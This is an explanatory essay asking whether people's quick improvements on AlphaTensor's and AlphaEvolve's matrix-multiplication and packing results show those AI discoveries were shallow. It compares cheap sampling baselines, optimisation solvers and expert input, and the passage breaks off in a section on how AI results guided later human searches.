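# Does Rapid Human Catch-Up Show That AI Algorithm Discoveries Were Shallow?

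## What AI systems discovered and what counts as people catching up

Since October 2022, a handful of AI systems have found new algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for computing something, and new mathematical constructions, such as tighter packings of shapes. The two most relevant systems here are AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Their most discussed results were faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. People often responded quickly with results of their own. Within three days of the AlphaTensor paper's publication, two researchers in Austria had improved on one of its algorithms. Some people take that speed as a sign that the AI results were shallow. Whether it is depends on what the results were and on what "catching up" and "shallow" mean.

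### Counting multiplications

To multiply two 2×2 matrices the way schools teach it, one pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. There are four entries in the answer and each takes two multiplications, so the whole job takes eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second rows (e, f) and (g, h). Strassen's seven products are:

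p₁ = a(f − h), p₂ = (a + b)h, p₃ = (c + d)e, p₄ = d(g − e), p₅ = (a + d)(e + h), p₆ = (b − d)(g + h), p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The top-right entry of the answer should be af + bh. Adding p₁ and p₂ gives af − ah + ah + bh, and the two ah terms cancel. The other three entries come from similar sums, such as p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ for the top-left.

Saving one multiplication this way takes 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs four, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. It becomes worthwhile because the letters can also stand for matrices. Adding two 1,000×1,000 blocks takes a million additions, while multiplying them the school way takes a billion multiplications, so avoiding one block multiplication is worth many extra block additions. This is why people who study the problem count multiplications and mostly ignore additions.

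Strassen's recipe can multiply two 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks. It needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven products of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the school method's 64. The same trick works at 8×8, 16×16 and so on, saving a larger share of the multiplications each time. A recipe that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications can multiply large N×N matrices in a number of steps that grows as N to the power log R / log n. That power is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's.

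A recipe of this sort for matrices of one fixed size is called a multiplication scheme, and the fewer multiplications of single entries it uses, the better it is. The format gives the sizes, so 4×5×5 means a matrix with 4 rows and 5 columns times a 5×5 matrix. A scheme may not swap the order of a product, because for blocks A and B, AB and BA are usually different. People have long had 4×4 recipes with fewer than 49 multiplications that break this rule, but those recipes don't work on blocks, so they don't count as records.

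Shmuel Winograd proved soon after Strassen's discovery that multiplying two 2×2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications. Even for 3×3 matrices, the minimum is unknown, and the best known scheme, which uses 23 multiplications, dates from 1976.

Whether a scheme works also depends on the kind of numbers in the matrices. In characteristic 2, the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, any term that appears twice vanishes, so a scheme that leaves an extra 2x in one of its answers is correct there but wrong for ordinary numbers. A scheme for ordinary numbers also works in characteristic 2 if all its coefficients are whole numbers. Researchers often search in characteristic 2 first and then try to adapt what they find to ordinary numbers.

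### How the two systems search

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe AlphaTensor, which turns the search for a multiplication scheme into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, with one axis for the entries of the first matrix, one for the second and one for the answer. It has a 1 wherever a product of two entries belongs in an answer entry, and 0 everywhere else, so 2×2 matrices give a 4×4×4 array with eight 1s. Each move is one multiplication. The program picks which entries of the first matrix to add together, which entries of the second, and which answer entries the product should go into, then subtracts that product's contribution from the board. In most interesting formats, it has more than a trillion possible moves at each step. Once only zeros remain, the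 list of moves is a correct scheme. Each move loses a point, so the shortest game scores highest. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead from them, and finished games become training data for the network, a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Good schemes to learn from were scarce, so the DeepMind team also made five million practice puzzles by adding random moves together, which produced boards whose solutions they already had.

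AlphaEvolve uses a language model to search for programs, rather than playing a game. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that returns a score. The system then repeatedly builds a prompt from the best earlier programs and their scores, asks Google's Gemini models for edits, runs and scores the edited program, and stores it for later rounds. For matrix multiplication, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, began with a standard numerical search routine and had the models rewrite it, so the system evolved the search program, which then produced the multiplication schemes. A program's score combined the lowest number of multiplications it reached for each matrix format with the share of random starts that got there. The team rounded coefficients to whole or half numbers to keep the final scheme exact.

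Some of the counts the two systems reached, beside the school method and the best earlier scheme:

| Format | Numbers | School method | Best before | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | characteristic 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 (AlphaTensor) |
| 5×5×5 | characteristic 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×5×5 | ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×4×4 | complex | 64 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve) |
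| 4×5×6 | ordinary | 120 | 93 | 90 (AlphaEvolve) |
| 6×6×6 | ordinary | 216 | 153 | 156 (AlphaEvolve) |

The last row, 6×6×6, is one of two formats where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best earlier count. Across all 54 formats, it improved on that count in 14 and equalled it in 38. Novikov and colleagues mention that their evolved programs often ran out of memory on formats beyond 5×5×5. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it was also applied to more than 50 open problems in other branches of mathematics, where it rediscovered the best existing answer in roughly 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%.

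Both systems depend on a score that a computer can check, because they make a great many guesses, nearly all of them bad, and no person could grade them at that pace. Matrix multiplication schemes suit this approach because a computer can multiply out the brackets, check that every answer has the right terms and count the products. The test also filters out the false claims that language models are prone to make. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator their system's main limitation, since it excludes much of natural science, where somebody has to run the experiment. But automatic scoring also helps later researchers, because a published scheme gives them a fixed target that they can verify in moments, and they can use the same score to guide their own searches.

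People also do more of the work than the phrase "AI discovery" suggests. Someone has to choose what the search varies, what it holds fixed and how it scores candidates. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its mathematical discoveries, and advised on how to pose them. Accounts differ on how long this work takes. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, most of the mathematical experiments were set up in a matter of hours, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists spending many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Both are probably right about different problems, since the set-up can be quick when the score is as simple as a count of multiplications.

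### What counts as catching up

Catch-up can mean that people match, beat, generalise or explain an AI result after it is published, and these are quite different achievements.

Matching means reaching the same count by another route. In Austria, Manuel Kauers and his student Jakob Moosbauer matched AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in characteristic 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, their program ran for a week from scratch and found a scheme unrelated to AlphaTensor's. Beating means reaching a lower count in the same setting, as the pair did when they reduced the 5×5 count from 96 to 95. A scheme with 47 multiplications in characteristic 2 and one with 48 for complex numbers are records in different settings, so neither beats the other.

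Generalising a result means extending it to sizes or kinds of numbers that the AI system did not cover. The AlphaTensor paper has a good example, though it isn't strictly catch-up because the team itself did it before publication. AlphaTensor had found schemes for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal with opposite signs) by a column of numbers, for sizes 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues saw a pattern in these schemes, extended it to every size n, and proved that it always works with (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. At n = 10 that is 54 multiplications, compared with 90 for the plain method. For large n, the new scheme needs about n²/2 multiplications, half as many as the previous best.

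Explaining is the hardest to define. It means giving a reason why a scheme with so few multiplications exists, preferably one that helps people decide what to try next. AlphaTensor doesn't provide reasons for its choices, and Quanta Magazine notes that this makes its successes hard to learn from. A computer search can match or beat a record without anyone understanding the result any better, so a lower multiplication count isn't evidence that anyone has explained it.

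AI systems also catch up with one another, which is separate from people catching up. After AlphaEvolve, programmers released open-source systems built on the same loop; *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another such system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. These results are evidence of how fast a laboratory loses its lead, not of what people could have done without AI.

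### What counts as shallow

"Shallow" is just as loose a word, and people who use it in this argument may have any of four complaints in mind.

The margins are small. Of AlphaEvolve's 14 improved formats, seven improved by a single multiplication and none by more than three, a saving of 1.3% to 4.5% of the earlier count. Small savings can still grow when a scheme is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks. Going from 49 to 47 multiplications saves 4% on a 4×4 matrix, but 22% on a 4,096×4,096 matrix, where the scheme is applied at six levels.

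Another complaint is that the result took little effort, but that depends on whose effort is counted and when. AlphaTensor needed a week of training on a large bank of Google's own chips. A person may need far more effort to find the same scheme before anyone knows it exists than afterwards, so the critic and the defender of an AI result can each pick the figure that suits them.

A third is that few people had worked on the problem, so the old record was weak. There are many possible formats, and a record that one person set in passing is easier to beat than one that has survived decades of attempts.

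The last is that the result is a list of coefficients that happens to work, with no idea that helps anyone solve the next problem. Kauers raised this complaint with Quanta Magazine. He pointed out that matrix schemes are a combinatorial puzzle well suited to computer search anyway, and said that a qualitatively new algorithmic idea from machine learning would be a "game changer".

Different tests of whether a result is shallow can disagree, so someone who knows only how quickly people matched it could badly misjudge it. Suppose the best known scheme for some format uses 200 multiplications, and a dozen groups have tried for thirty years to lower that number. An AI system finds a scheme with 199. A graduate student reads the paper, notices that the new scheme has an unusual symmetry, restricts an ordinary search program to schemes with that symmetry, and finds her own 199 by evening. Over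 the next year, the same restriction lowers the record in forty other formats. The AI system's result looks shallow if judged by its half-percent margin or by the single afternoon the student needed to match it. But it also solved a problem that many people had failed to solve, and it introduced an idea that spread.

### Three readings of fast catch-up

The easy-gains reading is that people caught up with AI results quickly because the results were easy improvements on neglected problems. The guidance reading is that people caught up quickly because they learned from the AI result where and how to search. The acceleration reading is that AI found results somewhat earlier than people, who were about to find them anyway.

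All three readings can be partly true, even of one result. A format may have had little attention, an AI result may send people back to it, and they may use a program they were already writing for another purpose. The right reading can also differ between results, so the explanation for a 4×5×6 scheme need not hold for a sphere packing. Still, the three readings lead to different expectations.

If the gains were easy, there should be few recorded earlier attempts at the problems where AI did well, and ordinary methods should do equally well when someone applies them to those problems without looking at the AI's answer. On problems that many able people had worked on for years, AI systems should mostly match or fall short of the best earlier results.

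If guidance was what mattered, follow-up work should cluster on the formats the AI paper reported and start from its schemes, or at least its numbers. We should also find that researchers who already had the tools had not tried, or had thought the attempt hopeless. Comparable formats with no AI result should improve more slowly.

If an AI system accelerated a discovery that people would have made anyway, the period before publication should show records already falling steadily, methods in print or in progress that reach the same count, and occasionally a group that independently reaches the same result at the same time. For example, AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 90 multiplications for the 4×5×6 format, and Novikov and colleagues note that concurrent work had also found one with 90.

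## The view that AI took easy gains on neglected problems

People can state far more mathematical problems than they have time to work on, and the easy-gains view rests more on this than on anything about AI. If someone applies a new search tool to enough of these problems, it will break some weak records, and other people will then break the new ones about as easily. People who hold versions of this view come from different fields and don't all object to the same thing.

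### The critics

Mackenzie (2023), in *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, asked specialists about AlphaTensor. J. M. Landsberg, a mathematician at Texas A&M University, was the harshest, saying that the work "has not advanced our scientific knowledge", although it had drawn interest to the problem. Landsberg judges progress by the exponent, the power of N that describes how the number of operations grows when multiplying very large N×N matrices. Mathematicians had lowered it to 2.37188 by 2023 with algebraic methods. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices gives an exponent of about 2.78, and only in characteristic 2, so it does not improve on that result.

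This complaint is about importance, and an unimportant result can still be hard to get. The methods behind the 2.37 figure are useless at any practical size, so finding schemes for small formats is a separate problem with its own difficulties. Mackenzie's other evidence is more relevant to whether the gains were easy. AlphaTensor lowered the count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×4 matrix from 64 to 63, and Kauers and Moosbauer lowered it to 62 within a week. Grey Ballard, a computer scientist at Wake Forest University, also told Mackenzie that he knew of nobody who had used AlphaTensor's algorithms.

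Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raises more specific doubts in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), though he warns that he is not a mathematician and welcomes corrections. He was impressed by AlphaEvolve's breadth. It improved on the best known answers to thirteen mathematical problems, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier program search with a language model, had dealt with four when the company announced it. But he points out that AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the scheme therefore needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications, which is no improvement on Strassen's 49. Davis is right about that use, but his objection doesn't affect the record for matrices of complex numbers.

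Davis's best-known example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, which nobody proved until 1953, but in 11 dimensions it is still unknown. Before AlphaEvolve, the best arrangement had 592 spheres, and mathematicians had proved that no arrangement can have more than 868. AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Davis reckons that this closes 0.36% of the gap, or one sphere out of 276.

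That percentage reflects how little anyone can prove as much as how little AlphaEvolve achieved. If the true answer were 593, AlphaEvolve would have solved the problem completely, and the figure would still be 0.36%. Davis grants that mathematicians have got excited about smaller gains. His stronger point is a comparison with the previous record. Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 by studying highly symmetric arrangements, in a 26-page paper that spends one paragraph on 11 dimensions and also sets records in 10 and 14. To Davis, that work looks more likely to lead to further results than an arrangement with one more sphere and no explanation. It does look more fruitful, but AlphaEvolve still beat a recent record that a specialist had set with a new method, so the problem is hard to describe as neglected.

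Davis also asks for information that DeepMind had not published. It had released the statements of the thirteen problems where AlphaEvolve did better than anyone before, but not of the thirty-seven or more where it didn't, and it had not said how much human time or computing the results took. Without the other problems, nobody can check whether the successes cluster on problems that few people had tried. The later study of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, partly meets the first request. For example, it covers packing 11 cubes into a larger cube, where AlphaEvolve found a better packing, and also 9, 10 and 12 cubes, where AlphaEvolve only equalled the old packings. Information about the resources used is still missing. *EvoX* (2026) presents a rival program search that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 rounds, but notes that the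 resources the two systems used can't be compared because DeepMind hasn't published how many rounds AlphaEvolve took.

For people who work on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, beating human records is routine. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by an academic, says that researchers in the field have been doing it "pretty much forever" and points to the annual Humies awards for such results, one of which the blogger won. The post describes AlphaEvolve's problems as important but obscure. On this view, the records are not what makes AlphaEvolve interesting. The blogger doesn't consider its use of a language model new either, since people had been using such models to write and modify programs for some time before AlphaEvolve. But the model brings knowledge of the problem, which makes its changes more sensible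 than the random mutations of older systems.

The most direct statement of the easy-gains reading is a second-hand report of a remark by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In a Hacker News thread about the 67-problem study, a user called vatsachak wrote that Litt had pointed out on Twitter that nobody had previously applied much computing power to many of the problems. The same user added that people had since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's inequalities rather easily. Because this is an unknown user's paraphrase, it is weak evidence of exactly what Litt claimed.

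Litt is more generous in an interview with Epoch AI, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He says that mathematicians specialise so narrowly that "basically all problems are attention-bottlenecked". Sometimes only about ten people understand the statement of a problem, and it may not be very difficult, but nobody has had time to work on it. He calls AlphaEvolve a "baby version" of automated search and expects such searches to matter a good deal, because they can try the first obvious idea with little effort, even on a passing question that a mathematician might not spend three days on.

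So Litt agrees that many gains are easy but doesn't think that makes them worthless. If thousands of easy gains remain, a tool that collects them is useful even if none of the results is deep. In Li and Litt (2026), *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, a conversation that the investment firm a16z published in September, he also counts an AI system's solution of the Erdős unit distance problem among the impressive results. That problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It dates from 1946, and many people have worked on it.

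### Nine problems at twenty dollars each

If AlphaEvolve's gains were easy, much cruder methods should find them too. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper (three from analysis, two from combinatorics and four from geometry). Each method got $20 worth of language-model calls per problem. AlphaEvolve isn't open to outsiders, so they used the open-source ShinkaEvolve as the sophisticated competitor. One of the three researchers works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and another had been an intern there. All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

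They compare it with two baselines, simple methods that a sophisticated one ought to beat. Random sampling asks the language model for a program 2,000 times, without showing it earlier attempts, then runs all the programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without crashing, shows them to the model with their scores and asks for 20 more. Each run lasts ten rounds and starts from scratch, and six runs produce 1,200 programs in all. Better programs are no more likely to be picked, so the method lacks the selection step that defines evolutionary search.

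The table compares their results with the earlier ones that the AlphaEvolve team set out to beat. The arrows show whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Problem | What the search chooses | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 3 coefficients | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
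| Largest to smallest distance among 16 points ↓ | 32 coordinates | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points ↑ | 22 coordinates | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square ↑ | 78 positions and radii | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | step function of any length | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
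| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | step function of any length | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | step function of any length | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | set of whole numbers of any size | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | hundreds of points in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

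Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Random sampling matched or beat them on four and two, respectively. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the elaborate parts of these systems, such as the rules for choosing which programs to build on, add little.

The third column is the more useful comparison for judging whether the gains were easy. For $20, sequential sampling beat the earlier result in the first four rows but fell short of it in the other five. In the first four problems, the solution is a fixed-length list of between 3 and 78 numbers. In the other five, it is a function or set of any length, or hundreds of points in 11 dimensions. On this evidence, the gains were easy on about half the problems, and those were the small ones.

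AlphaEvolve's margin on those five problems may come more from money and expert help than from a better search. Gideoni and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because its budget was probably much larger than theirs and its prompts contained more knowledge of each problem. They do cite later Google DeepMind work on proofs of open theorems, in which a very simple program search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

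The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is less solid than the headline result suggests. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck plays a part in each result. In their earlier workshop abstract, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. In the full paper, for which they adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to help it, random sampling did so on four. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two of the nine in both versions.

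The paper's most useful finding is about how people formulate a problem for a search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it never goes negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of these two distances can't fall below some constant, whose exact value nobody knows. Any function's product is an upper bound on the constant, so finding a function with a smaller product can improve the best known bound. In 2017 Felipe Gonçalves, Diogo Oliveira e Silva and Stefan Steinerberger built such a function from four Hermite polynomials, chose the weights by computer and got 0.3523. AlphaEvolve used the same four polynomials, found slightly better weights and got 0.3521, as did every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried.

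They then reformulated the problem, allowing eight pieces instead of four and rescaling the polynomials so that rounding errors wouldn't ruin the calculation. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. This improved the result by another 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the original formulation. A formulation can also limit the result. When they capped the radius of the circles in the packing problem at 0.1, a little below what the best packings need, all three methods got stuck at 2.514.

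Adding more terms is a natural idea, and Henry Cohn and Felipe Gonçalves had already used it in 2019 to get a bound of about 0.328, well below both 0.3482 and AlphaEvolve's 0.3521. So AlphaEvolve had improved on an outdated figure. It couldn't have made the larger improvement because its users had fixed the number of terms in advance.

The advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains a page of tips, such as putting larger circles in the middle and using particular optimisation routines. With those tips it found its best packing in three runs out of three, and with a bare description of the problem in one out of three. Three runs is a tiny sample, but the tips clearly weren't general advice for packing circles, because when Gideoni and colleagues gave them to the two baselines, both did worse than without them. Gideoni and colleagues suspect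 that somebody wrote the tips after seeing the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tended to make.

The pattern also holds in one test of algorithm design outside mathematics. ALE-Bench is a set of optimisation tasks that are too hard to solve exactly in practice, so the aim is to find a good heuristic. On ten of these tasks, with 50 programs per task, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Individuals can now make small gains of this kind for little money. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a minimal program search that cost $28 and set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles into a square. The records were checked and accepted into Packomania, an online database of the best known packings for each number of circles. The database includes packings of more than 200 circles, and probably few people had spent even a few hours on a case such as 107.

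### Standard solvers and the skill of posing a problem

Cheap sampling still relies on a language model, so a stricter test of the easy-gains reading is whether people can get the same results without one. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, did this with two optimisation solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. A solver takes a list of variables, constraints and something to maximise or minimise, and searches for the best values. It has no built-in information about circles or hexagons. In a typical run, the solver spent up to 5,000 seconds improving random starting points and then up to 10,000 seconds on a full search, for a total of up to about four hours.

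One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 32 circles of any size into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.93794, and the solvers used by Berthold and colleagues reached 2.93957. Berthold and colleagues needed hardly any expertise to state the problem, because it uses the textbook rules. Each circle must stay inside the square, and the distance between two centres must be at least the sum of the two radii. They also added the condition that the circles can't cover more area than the square has. Any valid packing already satisfies this condition, but adding it helped the solvers find good answers.

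Hexagons took more work. AlphaEvolve had packed 11 and 12 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest outer hexagon it could find, with sides of 3.93010 and 3.94192 respectively. The solvers reduced these to 3.92451 and 3.94165. Because hexagons can rotate, the distance between their centres isn't enough to tell whether two of them overlap. Berthold and colleagues used a theorem from 1902, the Farkas lemma, to express the condition that two hexagons don't overlap as a few equations in extra variables. They say this takes some background in optimisation but is within reach of anyone with a graduate education in the field.

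The off-the-shelf solvers depended on formulations that people had to design. For polygons, Berthold and colleagues tried five versions of the model on 750 test cases. The best one included a redundant rule about the minimum distance between centres, which raised the number of cases where the solvers found a valid packing from 416 to 734. Ordering the shapes from left to right made the answer worse in 539 cases and better in two, though it looks sensible because it keeps the solver from wasting time on relabelled copies of the same packing. A novice would get these choices wrong. People made them, as they made the same kind of choice in the other study when they went from four Hermite polynomials to eight.

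Other results in the same paper are stronger evidence of neglect, because AI had no part in them. The solvers beat 2012 records for packing triangles and squares inside pentagons, and a 2002 record for packing 12 triangles in a square. They also found better arrangements for fitting 9 and 15 equal circles into the smallest ellipse, where the records had last been improved in 2007, and took less than a minute to find the best one. If solvers given a well-posed model can beat records this old in a minute, many others must be just as easy to beat, and an AI system that beats a few of them hasn't shown much.

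AI was the first to improve the 1998 record for packing 11 cubes into a larger cube, a side length of 2.9121 times that of the small cubes. AlphaEvolve found 2.894531, which the 67-problem study reported in November 2025, and the solvers then found 2.89445. Berthold and colleagues list the 1998 value as the one they beat, although they cite the study that contains AlphaEvolve's. Two quite different methods improved a 27-year-old record by 0.6%, with results about 0.003% apart. This suggests that the old packing was easy to improve, despite what Berthold and colleagues describe as a lot of earlier research.

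Their timing also fits the easy-gains reading. Zuse Institute Berlin, where several of them work, says the first of these improvements on AlphaEvolve came just weeks after Google published its results. Two of the five work for the company that sells Xpress, and the other three belong to the institute that develops SCIP, so all of them had a reason to show what solvers can do. This motive hardly matters for the packings, since anyone can check whether circles overlap, but it matters more for the choice of problems, because they picked a class that suits their tools. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that after other people had improved on AlphaEvolve's first constructions for one family of packings, a brief further run of the system produced a construction better than theirs.

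The AI systems and the solvers are less distinct than they appear when treated as competitors. Berthold and colleagues note that when a programmer tried to reproduce AlphaEvolve's circle packing with the open-source system OpenEvolve, the language model's final program called a standard optimisation routine from a free software library. The AI chose a good starting arrangement and a suitable routine, and a person who knew the field would have chosen something similar.

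### Two older cases

Something similar happened earlier with DeepMind's AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaTensor. In 2023 it searched for short sorting routines in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out directly, treating each instruction as a move in a game. It found routines with 17 instructions for sorting three numbers and 42 for sorting five, down from 18 and 46 in the human versions. Programmers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. Within two months Cassio Neri published a routine for three numbers that he reported was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later showed that enumerative search, which works through possible programs systematically and discards equivalent ones, could produce such routines without machine learning.

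Routines for sorting three to five numbers are so short that a systematic search can cover much of the space of candidate programs, which made the follow-ups possible. Sorting is among the most studied problems in computing, so these routines weren't neglected in the ordinary sense, but few people had tried to remove single instructions from them by machine.

The other case is neural architecture search, in which a program designs the layout of a neural network. Researchers had built elaborate systems for this, some of which needed a great deal of computation. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as a leading system on two standard benchmarks. The designers had already built most of the good ideas into the set of layouts the program could choose from, so random picks gave good networks. Gideoni and colleagues found much the same with language models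 in 2026.

### Where the cheap methods stop

This is good evidence that the search machinery of systems like AlphaEvolve deserves less credit than it got, but weaker evidence that the AI did little. In the Gideoni study, a language model wrote all of the thousands of programs under both baselines. The baselines are simple in that their code fits in one file, but that code calls Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost a great deal to build and was trained on much of what people have written about optimisation. The study therefore compares AI with elaborate scaffolding to AI with almost none. It did not test whether a person with an ordinary optimiser would have done as well, and the solver studies answer that question only for geometric problems, such as packings and the ratio of distances among points.

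Cheap methods fell far short on the kissing number problem. Both baselines stopped at 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve at 402, when people already had 592 and AlphaEvolve had 593. Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to write out a solution directly, without extending known constructions in their first answers. A search that starts from scratch has to rediscover decades of work before it can improve on the record.

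Solvers do no better on the kissing number. Berthold and colleagues say that the problem is simple to write down but that the size of the model quickly becomes an obstacle. Packing 32 circles in a square means choosing 96 numbers and keeping 496 pairs of circles apart, while arranging 593 spheres in 11 dimensions means choosing 6,523 numbers and keeping 175,528 pairs apart. In 2026, Gideoni and colleagues still measured their methods against 593, and neither $20 of sampling nor an off-the-shelf solver had come near it. The result that Davis's 0.36% describes is therefore a poor example of an easy gain.

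It is unclear whether AlphaEvolve could have found it without help. The 67-problem study is by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, so it reflects the experience of skilled mathematicians who used the system for months on many kinds of problem. According to Gideoni and colleagues' summary of the study, a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether the search improved a bound or got stuck. When the system produced long, obscure programs, Georgiev and his co-workers also used hints in the prompt to push it towards shorter ones. The AlphaEvolve team had likewise found better matrix multiplication schemes by occasionally building human ideas into the code.

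This is testimony from practice rather than a measurement. Measuring the effect of advice would require running the same problems many times with and without it, and the closest to this is the three-run comparison on circle packing. But the people who gave the testimony had no incentive to play down the system, and their account is consistent with what happened to the uncertainty inequality.

Expert advice complicates the view that AI took easy gains. If a problem can be solved only after a specialist picks the right theorem, then not just any tool could have solved it. But the problem may have lacked only a specialist's attention, which AlphaEvolve prompted. Tao and Gómez-Serrano worked on dozens of problems, some of which hadn't received that much expert attention in years. For those problems, the right comparison would be what the same experts could do in the same hours with a good solver,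 and nobody has tested this.

Multiplying 4×4 matrices is the hardest case to explain as an easy gain, because the problem was not neglected. Mathematicians and computer scientists all learn about it as students, and Strassen's count of 49 multiplications had stood since 1969. Mackenzie reports that specialists had considered combinatorial search, which looks for schemes by trying combinations, too inefficient to be worth much, because its running time grows exponentially with matrix size. Ballard had tried it himself, and he was impressed that the DeepMind team could solve problems of this size with a combinatorial technique.

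## The view that AI results showed researchers where to search

Strassen's count of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices had stood for 53 years when AlphaTensor reached 47 in characteristic 2. Kauers and Moosbauer quickly also reached 47, using a search method they already had. The problem's difficulty alone does not easily explain both the long delay and the quick second result. Both make sense if AlphaTensor showed researchers where to search, because a search can take little effort once somebody has shown that there is something to find.

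Researchers can take the object an AI produced, here a list of coefficients, and keep working on it. They can also adopt the method that produced it, or learn only that an improvement exists and search with their own tools. AlphaTensor allows an unusually clean comparison because the same two people used the same technique on two matrix formats, starting from AlphaTensor's scheme for one and working without it for the other.

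### Two results from one search method

When DeepMind published the AlphaTensor paper on 5 October 2022, Kauers and Moosbauer were already running their own computer search, according to Quanta Magazine. Most such searches start from scratch with a guiding idea, but theirs repeatedly alters a correct scheme to try to save a multiplication. Three days later they replied with a short note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} Is Still Not the End of the Story* (2022). The title includes the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors.

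The note gives two schemes, both for characteristic 2. For 5×5 matrices, the pair started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96 multiplications and altered it until they could remove one, which left 95. For 4×4 matrices, they started from the standard method, which uses 64 multiplications, and reduced the count to 47.

The press accounts of these weeks contain some errors. Quanta Magazine says the 4×4 search took a week of computation. That fits into three days only if the search ran on several processors at once, or if the pair added the scheme to a later version of the note. The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) describes a drop from 80 to 76 multiplications as a 5×5 result, but that record is for the 4×5×5 format.

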